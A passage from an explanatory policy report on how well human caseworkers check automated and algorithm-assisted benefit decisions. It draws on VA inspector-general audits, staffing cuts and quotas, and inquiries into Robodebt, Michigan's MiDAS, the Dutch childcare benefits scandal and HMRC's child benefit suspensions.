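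Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the release goes badly.

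### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Grimon and Mills compared people who had a score with people who didn't, while Angelova and colleagues compared people's decisions with the algorithm's. Advice can improve a person's decisions even if she would do better by always following it. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a software fault and judged caseworkers by whether they acted as they would have if the score had been calculated correctly. Reviewers could be good at noticing miscalculated scores but still be poor at improving on correctly calculated ones.

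The people in these studies also had different advantages over the software. In Allegheny and Colorado, caseworkers, unlike the software, knew what the caller had said, which may be the most important fact in the case. Colorado's agency limited the information the tool used, partly to remind caseworkers that their own knowledge mattered. Bail judges also had extra information, but most used it badly. They had less to add because they were predicting the same outcomes as the algorithm, whereas in child protection, the law and the caseworkers' own aims go well beyond the chance of foster care.

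The effect of review time is harder to assess. De-Arteaga and colleagues say Allegheny's caseworkers had time to inspect the records, and the Colorado teams could spend longer on difficult cases. But neither group of researchers compared heavy caseloads with light ones, so the records can't show how many more mistakes reviewers would catch with an extra ten minutes. Laboratory findings that hurried people accept more flawed advice are still more direct evidence on this point.

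None of these workplaces gave people balanced feedback. A judge may hear that a defendant she released was arrested again, but she can't find out whether someone she detained would have behaved well. In Colorado, when the team decided not to investigate a family, the family often never learned it had been reported, and the team might hear of the child again only if someone made another report. This may help explain why some judges reacted strongly to a single alarming case, although the researchers didn't test whether better feedback would help.

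A benefits office differs from all three workplaces because most of its decisions concern facts rather than forecasts. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found excessive trust in automation in tasks with a knowable right answer, such as diagnosing a fault. Excessive distrust of algorithms is more common when people are predicting someone's behaviour. Dana's wages and her reason for leaving the warehouse are matters of fact, so her caseworker may be more likely than a bail judge or a hotline worker to accept a wrong recommendation.

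Her agency could also find out much more easily whether its reviewers catch mistakes, because a sample audit doesn't require waiting two years for outcomes or estimating how a detained person would have behaved if released. If the sample included both claims that caseworkers changed and claims they approved, the agency could count the errors they corrected, missed and introduced.

### What public registers disclose

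Some governments publish algorithm registers, online lists of the software they use and what it does. The Dutch national register is meant to help citizens, journalists and supervisors check the government. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The city's register lists 18 systems in use, including Avola, which applies welfare law as a set of coded rules and helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits.

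The entry for Avola describes the data the system uses, the laws it applies, how to complain, and caseworkers' discretion over the final decision. According to de Troya and colleagues, it also states that the city has assessed the system's effects on privacy and fundamental rights. They mention no figures on how often caseworkers depart from Avola's result, or on whether they are right when they do. A resident can therefore learn that caseworkers are allowed to disagree with Avola, but not whether any of them ever has. One city's entry can't show what every register contains, but this one covers the kind of decision Dana is waiting for.

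De Troya and colleagues asked eight people from the city's staff, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices to map how Avola worked in practice. They identified hazards that nobody could have seen from the register alone, including wrongful denials and people's inability to contest them. The researchers also cite Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, which concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform. Auditors and academics have found that registers either contain too little information to be useful or are too technical for most citizens.

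Registers may still improve an agency's own habits. De Troya and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen (2025) suggesting that having to fill in an entry makes organisations take stock of their software and its risks. A required field for override figures might have a similar effect, since an agency that doesn't collect them would have to leave it blank. Green wants agencies to justify software publicly before they adopt it. That would go further, because the justification would have to include evidence that the promised human oversight works.

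For a system like Avola, the useful figures would be how many results caseworkers changed in each direction, and how many errors an audit found among both the changed and the unchanged cases. An agency could publish these totals without revealing anyone's file, though De Troya and colleagues explain that agencies can't disclose everything, partly because the data behind individual decisions are sensitive.

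## What caseworkers and auditors report under staff cuts

An override rate measures how often caseworkers disagreed with software, but not how long they spent on a file or why they stopped reading. Caseworkers can describe their time and reasons themselves, and auditors can reopen finished files to see what a reviewer missed.

### Work that software adds

The Roosevelt Institute drew on news coverage, research, official documents and private meetings, and did not survey staff itself. It expects chatbots to leave public employees with the hardest enquiries, often from people the chatbot has already failed to help. Their work may become more tiring even if the average call gets shorter.

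Software can also remove the conversations that teach reviewers about a case. New Hampshire's unemployment agency is exploring a chatbot that would question claimants and former employers in disputed claims, then summarise their answers for staff. If Dana lived there, she might explain her father's illness to the chatbot and never speak to the caseworker. If the summary left out the illness, the caseworker would be less likely to notice.

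Nevada is developing a tool for a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals. It will transcribe hearings, summarise the evidence and draft a decision for a person to approve or reject. Legal experts cited by the institute predict that reviewers may feel pressure to work as fast as the tool. A state official also called it "somewhat of a training tool" because it can retrieve laws that staff don't know. Reviewers who are learning the law from the tool are poorly placed to correct its mistakes.

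Caseworkers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) already spend time correcting software, according to their union, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE). AFGE's *Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to a congressional hearing in July, says that automated screening of veterans' private medical records can take 15 to 30 days before a caseworker sees them. The software sometimes misreads which conditions a veteran is claiming for, or marks a claim as ready to decide when it isn't. AFGE argues that caseworkers would finish sooner if they read the records themselves, but gives no timings to support this.

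A computer failure can also shorten a review, according to the union. If a caseworker must complete eight claims in an eight-hour day and the system is down for an hour, her manager is supposed to reduce the quota to seven, but AFGE reports that managers do this inconsistently. If the quota stays at eight, she has about 52 minutes for each claim instead of 60.

### A fast reviewer in Philadelphia

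The VA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, measured what happened when one authorizer in Philadelphia reviewed claims far faster than anyone else (*Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands of Decisions*, 2025). An authorizer gives a disability decision its last check, which usually requires opening several documents to confirm details such as the date of the claim and whether the decision covers every benefit.

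From fiscal year 2022 through 2024, the employee authorized about 85,300 claims and spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each, compared with a national average of about 21 minutes. Auditors examined a random sample of 32 decisions from the first half of 2024 and found at least one error in 27. Some errors led to wrong payments, and others affected only the records. The auditors concluded that some of the errors probably occurred because the employee hadn't opened the necessary documents.

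Managers knew about the pace. In October 2023, the district director told the Philadelphia office's director that it was "not physically possible" to authorize so many claims and do the job properly. The office's director replied that the employee received mostly simple claims, which a supervisor had already screened. The employee also supplied more than 35 per cent of the office's target for completed claims, and that target counted towards the director's own performance assessment. The office eventually set a limit of eight to ten claims an hour, which still left only six to eight minutes for each.

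The usual quality checks did not expose the problem. Reviewers generally checked three of the employee's decisions a month, about one in 790, and the employee met the quality standard in all three years.

Reviewing the same claims at the national average pace would have taken roughly 7,700 more hours a year, or the work of nearly four full-time employees. That estimate is probably too high if the claims really were simple. The sample also can't show how many errors the speed caused, because some errors began with caseworkers who had handled the claims earlier. A similar sample from authorizers who took 21 minutes would help distinguish the effect of speed from those earlier mistakes. Still, this evidence is much closer to the work of a benefits office than an experiment with alien puzzles is, and the official responsible for the final check appears to have skipped part of it.

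Caseworkers, not software, made these decisions, and the VA had enough recruits at the time. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports that the department added 7,300 claims processors under President Biden, an increase of more than 50 per cent. Despite this hiring, a review took only five minutes in an office that needed to meet its target.

### Automated grants to bereaved families

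In the VA's programme for survivors, software can grant a monthly benefit without anyone reviewing the decision. It reads death certificates and application forms, applies fixed rules, and writes the decision and the letter. It passes any claim it can't grant to a caseworker, so it can't refuse anyone by itself.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024. At least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault, although the evidence supported most of the grants. All 160 decisions in the sample failed to list the evidence properly. Most letters also omitted "favorable findings", such as a finding that military service caused the death. These findings bind the department in later reviews, but a family that never receives them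 may not know it can rely on them.

Nine of the 160 sampled grants involved a wrong payment. The auditors' best estimate was that about 5 per cent of all the grants did, but because the sample was small, they reported a cautious minimum of 2 per cent and $2.7 million. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims*, describes a family that was approved for $22,692 two days after applying. The grant depended on a link between hypertension and pulmonary hypertension, a different condition, and nobody had obtained the medical opinion needed to establish that link.

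Years earlier, in April 2020, a staff analyst had reported that the automated decisions were missing evidence and listed only the death certificate. The service that ran the programme decided that the letters supplied enough detail and closed the report the same month. The analyst had the information and competence to spot the fault but couldn't get it corrected.

Later quality checks were unlikely to reveal it either. The checklist for automated decisions covered whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result, but not whether the letter contained everything the law required. The VA replied that caseworker checklists are designed to catch variation between people, which fixed rules don't produce. That is a fair reason to use a different checklist, but checking whether the software followed its rules won't find an omission in the rules themselves,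 which will appear in every letter.

The inspector general also found faults in people's corrections to software. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimates that between April and September 2024, caseworkers made 9,900 overrides of their disability rating program's warnings and calculations that were unwarranted or lacked a valid justification. FedScoop reports that a dozen of these led to more than $67,000 in wrongful payments and medical costs. Some of the 9,900 may still have been correct, since the estimate includes overrides that only lacked a valid justification.

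### The July 2026 hearing

These audits mostly concern the years before the VA lost staff. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on a House subcommittee, told the hearing in July 2026 that the department had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She said the loss makes it harder to keep a person involved in decisions, and that unreliable tools had made examiners feel more like an "unpaid software tester". NOTUS reports a loss of 2,400 claims processors. If these figures cover the same jobs as the earlier hiring, the VA still has several thousand more processors than it did before that hiring.

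The department's use of AI grew over the same period, from 229 reported uses in 2024 to 367 in December 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. These counts cover the whole department, not only benefits. Thomas also noted that his office had found gaps in how the VA managed caseworkers' training in 2021, and that the VA had since carried out eight of the office's ten training recommendations.

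A VA official told the hearing that trained employees decide every disability claim. That is consistent with the inspector general's findings, because the 8,000 faulty decisions and letters concerned survivors' benefits. The loss of examiners can't explain those faults, which arose before the cuts in a process that no examiner reviewed. When auditors looked at 20 more automated decisions from September and October 2025, they found similar errors.

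The two parties disagreed more about staffing than about human review. The Office of Congressman Tom Barrett's *Barrett, VA Officials Discuss IT Modernization And Claim Processing in VA Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) reports that participants in the hearing, which Barrett, a Republican, chaired, discussed the need for safeguards to keep AI from making decisions without human oversight. Most of the cost of such oversight comes from employing the people who provide it.

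### Quotas on reviewers

VA employees told NOTUS they were rushing through files and making mistakes. The department had restored mandatory overtime, required staff to spend 80 per cent of their working hours on cases, and threatened to dismiss those who missed their targets. Employees said they were no longer excused for time lost to training or computer failures. A lawyer who represents veterans claimed that some employees had an incentive to accept an AI tool's answer and "just click approve", but no caseworker in the article reported doing this.

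The most detailed account of how a quota affects a review comes from the VA's appeals board. Its lawyers check decisions that veterans have challenged, and are supposed to consider each case afresh. One told NOTUS that some colleagues now send a case back as soon as they find one mistake, without looking for others. The case counts toward the board's quota, but if it contains three errors, the office that made the decision may correct only one, and the veteran would have to appeal again.

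In a survey commissioned by the board employees' union, about 97 per cent of lawyers said the new quotas made factual or legal errors more likely, and 93 per cent said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review. The survey measured opinions rather than actual errors, and the union was in a dispute with management about the quotas. The lawyers were also reviewing decisions made by people, so their answers are only indirect evidence about reviews of automated decisions.

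At the VA, the number of claims that had waited at least 125 days fell from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to around 70,000, although much of the decline in pending claims came before the change of administration, as new recruits finished training. The department's published accuracy rate, the share of claims free of error, also rose from about 79 per cent to about 83 per cent. If that measure is sound, the cuts did not make decisions less accurate overall.

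The inspector general's office finds a higher error rate than the VA does. Its head of audits and evaluations told NOTUS that the department uses a limited checklist, while her auditors look for any departure from law or policy. The gap therefore comes partly from what each counts as an error. A change in the VA's own rate is still informative if its checklist stayed the same.

Figures on denials are just as hard to interpret. NOTUS obtained internal data in which the share of claims denied rose from 35 per cent in fiscal year 2024 to 39 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Hurried caseworkers might have missed supporting evidence, or the claims might have been weaker. Auditors would need to reopen a sample of denied claims from both periods to find out.

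### Social Security and New Zealand

At the US Social Security Administration, the dispute is mostly about whether people can reach a caseworker at all. The agency cut more than 7,100 posts, over 13 per cent of its staff, while expanding online and automated services, according to International Business Times UK's *Applying for Disability Benefits*. Organisations that help people apply for disability benefits told researchers about jammed phone lines, missing paperwork and the loss of experienced staff who used to sort out complicated cases. A paralegal in Kansas City described cases "stuck in purgatory" because too few people were available to work on them.

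The agency reports that waits at field offices have fallen by 30 per cent and delays for disability hearings by 40 per cent, and that callers to its national helpline get through sooner. These figures and the advocates' accounts could both be accurate, because advocates tend to see the most difficult cases, which can get worse while the average improves. Disability applications also fell by 7 per cent in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. That could have shortened queues, and some people may have stopped applying because they couldn't get help. Neither the agency's figures nor the advocates' accounts measure how carefully staff check automated decisions.

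In August 2026, the Public Service Association, New Zealand's union for government workers, said a rushed law change had overwhelmed the Ministry of Social Development with paperwork. Some beneficiaries had their payments wrongly suspended, and thousands of pensioners missed a winter energy payment. People rather than software seem to have made these mistakes. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the union blames the combination of complex legislation and the earlier loss of hundreds of staff. The minister responsible, Louise Upston, said she expected the ministry to manage its workload.

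The union also argues that if people "can cause this much damage", automation with less oversight could cause more. That doesn't follow from this case, because software might have handled the extra paperwork without a backlog, or it might have applied one wrong rule to everyone. The suspensions are better evidence that staff need spare capacity when the law changes. An agency staffed only for a normal month will have nobody to review its software when that happens.

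### The pandemic surge

The surge in American unemployment claims during the pandemic is a somewhat better guide to the effect of workload, because no manager chose it. The state that Ho and colleagues describe thought it needed at least three times its usual staff but grew by only 42 per cent, so it had less than half the staff it considered necessary. To process every claim on schedule, staff would have had to complete a review that needed fifteen minutes in about seven.

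Agencies also let people wait. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants nationally waited over a month for their benefits. Waiting times are easy to measure, so the effects of understaffing appear there first. But waiting times also look better when caseworkers save time by leaving documents unopened.

Investigators later estimated that about 11 per cent of the unemployment benefit paid during the pandemic, or $100 billion, was fraudulent. Thin staffing may have let some of this fraud through, but agencies were also working under emergency conditions and adopting new software. The total doesn't measure how much fraud a full workforce would have stopped, or how many honest claimants agencies wrongly refused after hurried checks.

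### Interests and missing comparisons

Many of these accounts come from people with something to gain. Unions want to protect jobs, Budzinski was criticising a rival party's administration, and lawyers who represent veterans earn money from appeals. The VA and the Social Security Administration are defending their own management. An inspector general is more independent, but auditors often investigate complaints, so the Philadelphia employee was chosen for being unusual and can't be taken as typical of other authorizers.

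Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. In a private message, the VA's district director called the pace in Philadelphia impossible, even though the fast employee was helping the region complete its claims. The VA's quality staff agreed with auditors' findings of errors in the automated grants. Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans told Nieberg that he supports automation for claims that follow clear rules, but he expects people who rely on it to become complacent. He thinks the resources for checking will have to grow with the number of claims that software completes.

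These sources give plausible reasons why heavy workloads make reviews worse, but they don't measure the effect. At the VA, staff numbers fell while managers raised quotas, restored overtime and introduced more automation, so a rise in errors could come from any of these. The backlog also shrank, which may have reduced pressure on some caseworkers.

The department could test the effect of staffing if its regional offices lost different shares of their staff. Auditors would randomly sample claims from each office before and after the cuts, judge them by the same checklist, and compare the change in errors with the change in minutes spent on each claim. They would need to include claims that caseworkers denied. The Philadelphia audit suggests much of the information exists, because investigators could calculate one employee's review time to a tenth of a minute.

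## Public inquiries into failed automated systems

When a failure affects thousands of people, investigators can sometimes trace it to the budget that led to it. They have done so, with varying success, in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In all four places, an agency used software to look for wrongly paid benefits, then accused or cut off people who had done nothing wrong.

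Such investigations can explain how a check failed, but they can't show how often checks work, because governments don't appoint commissions to study offices where caseworkers routinely stop incorrect debts before the letters go out. Judged by these four cases alone, human review would appear to fail every time, whatever its true failure rate.

### Income averaging in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services devised Robodebt as a budget measure. The Minister for Social Services put it forward in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It began as a pilot in 2015, and later budgets expanded it. In the preface to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, criticised the lengths to which public servants went to oblige ministers on "a quest for savings".

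The scheme relied on income averaging. It divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, by 26 to get a figure for each fortnight. But a person's entitlement depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight.

Suppose that Dana lived in Australia. She earned A$2,000 a fortnight at the warehouse for half the year, then left to care for her father and claimed benefit for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$200. (The amounts are invented.)

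| | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on real earnings | Not claiming | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claiming | A$200 |

Averaging makes it look as if Dana received A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights, so she gets a demand for A$5,200 when she owes nothing.

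If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, the average would have matched her real earnings and the calculation would have been right. Averaging therefore does little harm to people with steady wages, but it can produce large false debts for people who move in and out of work, the group that unemployment benefits are largely for.

To catch this mistake, a caseworker needed to know when Dana left the warehouse. Checking the arithmetic would not have helped, because A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000. The government already held the yearly tax figures, but someone would have had to ask Dana or her employer for dates and payslips, and read them. For the oldest debts, the payslips would have been about five years old. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, the scheme wrongly calculated that hundreds of thousands of people owed money, and pursued them with little or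 no human oversight.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes many decisions that rejected income averaging. They were made by the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an external body that hears challenges to benefit decisions. Robodebt nevertheless ran until 2019. The department could have used these rulings as a free, though unsystematic, audit of its method.

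Holmes found dishonesty and collusion to stop the scheme's lack of legal foundation from coming to light, so some officials evidently knew that it had a legal problem. A caseworker with plenty of time might have cancelled the debts she reviewed, but only senior officials or ministers could end the use of averaging. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the report also criticised two government oversight bodies, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office.

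In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt based even partly on averaging, and Scott Morrison, then the prime minister, apologised that June. *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary on the website of APRA, Australia's financial regulator, records that the inquiry found, eight years after the budget measure, that the scheme's results were inaccurate and its method contrary to the Social Security Act. According to TRT World, the inquiry also found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

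### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide whether claimants had committed fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93 per cent of those it reviewed. Sander Levin, a US congressman from Michigan, then called for a review of every fraud case the system had decided automatically during that period.

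Because 93 of every hundred fraud findings were wrong, a caseworker could have improved the results by rejecting every finding unread, even though this would have let off the seven people who had committed fraud. If reviewers had rejected only half of the findings, at least 43 of every hundred people accused would still have faced a false accusation.

If the 93 per cent error rate held for all 53,633 cases, nearly 50,000 findings of fraud were wrong. But the state reviewed only some of the cases, and if it started with the most doubtful, a smaller share of the rest may have been wrong. A finding of fraud can also be wrong when the agency did pay too much, because the claimant may have made an honest mistake on the form, so we can't tell from the error rate how many of these people had received the right amount.

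We also can't infer from the error rate among automated fraud findings how well caseworkers would have done. To estimate that, the state would need the error rate among fraud findings in which staff took part. If that rate were much lower, supporters of human review would have a rare comparison based on real claims in a single agency. Laboratory experiments can't provide one, and the child-protection and bail studies concern forecasts rather than findings of fact.

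Such a comparison could easily mislead, though, because an agency doesn't usually divide its cases at random. Suppose it has 1,000 cases in which an employer has sent documents suggesting fraud, and half the claimants are guilty. In another 1,000 cases, the only evidence is a mismatch between two databases, and 5 per cent of the claimants are guilty. The agency gives the documented cases to staff and leaves the rest to software. The staff are so busy that they sign every accusation without reading the file.

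The findings that staff signed would be wrong 50 per cent of the time, and those made by software alone 95 per cent of the time. Human involvement would appear to have nearly halved the error rate, although the staff did nothing. The comparison could also understate the value of human review. If caseworkers received only the least clear cases, they might make more mistakes than the software even though they were doing useful work.

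Angelova and colleagues were able to compare bail judges with an algorithm partly because cases were assigned to the judges more or less at random. An unemployment agency could similarly assign flagged claims at random to either a brief or a thorough review. If that isn't possible, auditors could group past cases by type of evidence and compare error rates within each group.

Staff time to check the findings would have cost far less than the software. Fifteen minutes on each of the 53,633 cases comes to about 13,400 hours, or $845,000 at the Roosevelt Institute's figure of $63 an hour. The state's auditor general put the agency's spending on MiDAS at $60.8 million, as McClallen reported in the Michigan Star. Even a full hour on each case would have cost about $3.4 million, less than 6 per cent of that. The hourly figure is more recent than the cases, however, and the checks would have had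 to continue every year.

Caseworkers would still have depended on others to correct the software. In its response to an audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said it had sought a replacement for MiDAS because it could not change its systems quickly and efficiently. It had chosen a contractor in November 2022.

The US Department of Labor's rule against letting software determine fraud dates from January 2021, more than five years after the last of the cases Michigan reviewed.

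### Unexplained flags in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal has the clearest link to staffing. Parents paid for daycare and claimed part of the cost back from the Dutch tax authority. Coalition agreements in 2010 and 2012 promised closer surveillance of claimants while cutting the staff of the services that dealt with them, according to Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*. From 2013 the authority used an algorithm to extend its checks as cheaply as possible. The algorithm gave each claimant a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim was to be incorrect or fraudulent.

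Officials still handled the files that the algorithm selected, but Eychenne reports that even they did not understand the criteria behind the score. This seriously hampers review, because a reviewer with only a high score doesn't know which document would settle the matter, or when she has seen enough. If she knew that a claim was flagged because the declared hours exceeded the nursery's records, she could compare the two and close the file.

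One couple's experience fits this explanation. In 2014 the authority asked Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband to prove that they had spent their benefit on childcare, and when they sent the details, it asked for more documents. The account doesn't show what the official handling the file could see, so poor explanations may not have been the reason. An official who wanted to avoid blame for missing a fraud might have done the same.

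Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) argues that the risk model's design discriminated by nationality. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* agrees that the tool disproportionately flagged parents who weren't Dutch nationals. Both are human rights advocates with a case to make, but the harm was very large by any account. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, and some repayment demands reached six figures. The scandal brought down the Dutch government, as Amnesty International notes, so ministers did answer for it politically.

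An official who wanted to challenge such a score would have needed to know why the claim was rated high-risk and whether similar scores had proved right in the past. Checking past scores requires a sample of unflagged claims. If officials examine immigrants' claims much more often than other people's, they will find more mistakes among immigrants even if everyone makes mistakes at the same rate, and the findings will seem to justify the score.

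### Child benefit suspensions in the United Kingdom

In the British case, staff made every decision to stop a payment. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most people who move abroad lose their entitlement, but some keep claiming. In 2024 HMRC began using Home Office records of air passengers to look for them. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits central government.

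The Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants against its travel records and told HMRC which ones seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. It warned HMRC that a match was only a starting point. The records show an intention to travel, so a mother who cancelled her flight because a child was ill could appear to have left the country.

In the pilot, experienced staff therefore looked up each match in the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax. They dropped the case if the claimant still had a job in Britain. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the other claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the country.

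HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. It projected gross savings of £366 million over five years, a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. The Treasury agreed in the Autumn Budget of 2024 to fund more staff. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gives the number as 180.

HMRC had money for staff, but when the expansion began, the people it had planned to use weren't available. They worked on tax credits, an older benefit, and knew compliance work. HMRC used temporary staff instead. Reading PAYE records takes some judgement, because a regular payment may be a pension, and a company director can draw a salary while living abroad. HMRC decided that the check was too complicated for newcomers to do at the start, and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped.

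Operations, policy and analytical staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025. Two months later, a cross-government board gave final approval for wider use of the travel data, based on the pilot's results. HMRC had not told the board that it planned to change the process that produced those results. HMRC regarded the PAYE check as an internal matter outside the board's remit, which mainly covered data sharing.

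The table uses the National Audit Office's figures as of April 2026. "Eligible" includes claimants whom the late PAYE check cleared.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Suspended but eligible | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |
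| Suspended and ineligible | 2,245 (61%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

An earlier PAYE check would have spared many families, but not most of those affected. The check later cleared 5,327 people. If HMRC had excluded them from the start, it would still have suspended about 18,500 payments, roughly 48 per cent of them to eligible claimants. The late check was less strict than the pilot's, so a full check might have cleared fewer people.

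The travel data caused much of the rest. The first rollout covered absences over the previous five years instead of the planned 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. The data also covered only flights, so someone who flew from Belfast to Spain, came home through Dublin and crossed the land border could appear never to have returned. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive reported that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland (90 per cent) were eligible (Marks, 2026).

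The count of ineligible people is also uncertain. HMRC ended the benefit of claimants who didn't reply, some of whom may have been entitled to it but missed the letter or gave up. People travelling to most of Europe received a 14-page form with more than 70 questions. But HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which it believes made the share of eligible claimants look higher.

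Even the pilot had suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families. HMRC judged it a success because 61 per cent of its enquiries found an ineligible claim, compared with 50 per cent in other HMRC child benefit checks, and took this as support for suspending payments immediately. The return of 14 to 1 compares fraud and error prevented with money spent. It leaves out the weeks a family goes without child benefit, so a manager who watched only that ratio had no reason to object when the check moved.

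#### A signature without the evidence

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to suspend payments or end anyone's eligibility. Staff suspended each payment manually, following guidance. If that is right, a rule against solely automated decisions would not have helped the families. The staff could act on a case, but many lacked the experience to interpret the employment records, and the process no longer required anyone to look at those records first.

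HMRC fixed this fairly quickly. By the end of October it had trained the new staff to do a simpler PAYE check, and by mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments. It could presumably have given the same training in August. The National Audit Office recommends that if HMRC can't staff such an exercise as planned, it should reassess the risks, costs and benefits before deciding whether to go ahead.

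The warning signs came from claimants' phone calls. HMRC handled four calls for every 100 open enquiries in the week beginning 15 September, and 13 two weeks later. Complaints about child benefit checks as a whole did not rise, which suggests that people who have lost a payment try to get it back by phone before they think of complaining. An agency that relied on complaints would have taken longer to notice the problem.

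Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, says that HMRC learned in mid-October that dropping the check had affected some customers. Yet HMRC opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and did not stop opening them until the end of the month. A weekly cap on new enquiries, of the kind Lipsky thought governments would allow only in small pilots, would have reduced the damage while officials worked out what was wrong.

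Official statements during the episode gave very different impressions of its size. HMRC had restored about 15 per cent of the payments by the end of October, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) cites HMRC's report that it had restored payments in over 70 per cent of the initial cases by January. Marks's figures suggest that this was the share of closed cases, and that HMRC had restored payments in about 55 per cent of all cases. By late July, 61 per cent of closed cases had proved eligible. HMRC settled the easy cases first, and most ineligible claims took until January or February to confirm, so neither early figure was a good guide to the final one.

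HMRC's internal auditors found that no single senior official had been responsible for the exercise, and that staff had made key decisions at too low a level. The Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, called removing the check a "costly error", and Marks apologised. The temporary staff who suspended the payments seem to have escaped public blame, unlike the operators in Elish's account of the moral crumple zone.

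HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, again beginning each case with the PAYE check. It opened only 50 new enquiries a week at first, and a separate team checked every case. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything. In almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July, the claimant was ineligible, compared with 39 per cent in the first rollout. That share could change as slower cases close, but if it holds, roughly half of the people HMRC investigates will be entitled to their money. Most of them should now keep receiving it while they reply, and this may protect more families than the PAYE check does.

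### Paying for the repair

Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion in repayments and compensation, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). TRT World breaks down part of that total. In a 2020 settlement for about 400,000 people, the government agreed to cover more than A$720 million in debts it had unlawfully claimed, A$400 million in unlawful demands and A$112 million in compensation. After the inquiry uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, or up to A$548 million with legal and administrative costs.

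These amounts come to about A$1.8 billion at most, so the larger total must include other items. Much of that total is not a cost in the ordinary sense, because refunding an unlawful debt only returns money the government had no right to. The two compensation sums, A$587 million together, are a better measure of what the mistake added to public spending, though they exclude what the department spent on running the scheme and then unwinding it.

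The 2020 settlement paid the 400,000 people an average of A$280 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that planned laws would exempt payments to about 125,000 people from tax and income tests. If those are the people who share the A$475 million, they will receive an average of A$3,800 each. The difference is largely due to documents that the inquiry uncovered, since the harm the debts had caused changed little.

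Australia has also put money back into Services Australia, the agency that deals with claimants. Amanda Rishworth, then the social services minister, pointed to an extra A$228 million in 2023–24 to improve its frontline services and A$1 billion in additional funding since October 2022. Her party was in opposition when the scheme began, so she had a reason to contrast this funding with the previous government's record. It isn't clear how much of the money pays for people to check decisions, and the agency might have needed much of it anyway.

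HMRC, by comparison, had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation by April 2026, or about £63 each. They made up roughly one in 280 of the claimants whose payments it wrongly suspended. HMRC backdated payments for everyone it found eligible, but offered compensation only to those who could show financial loss or distress. The low total may therefore mean that few people asked for compensation, or that few could prove the harm a missed payment had caused.

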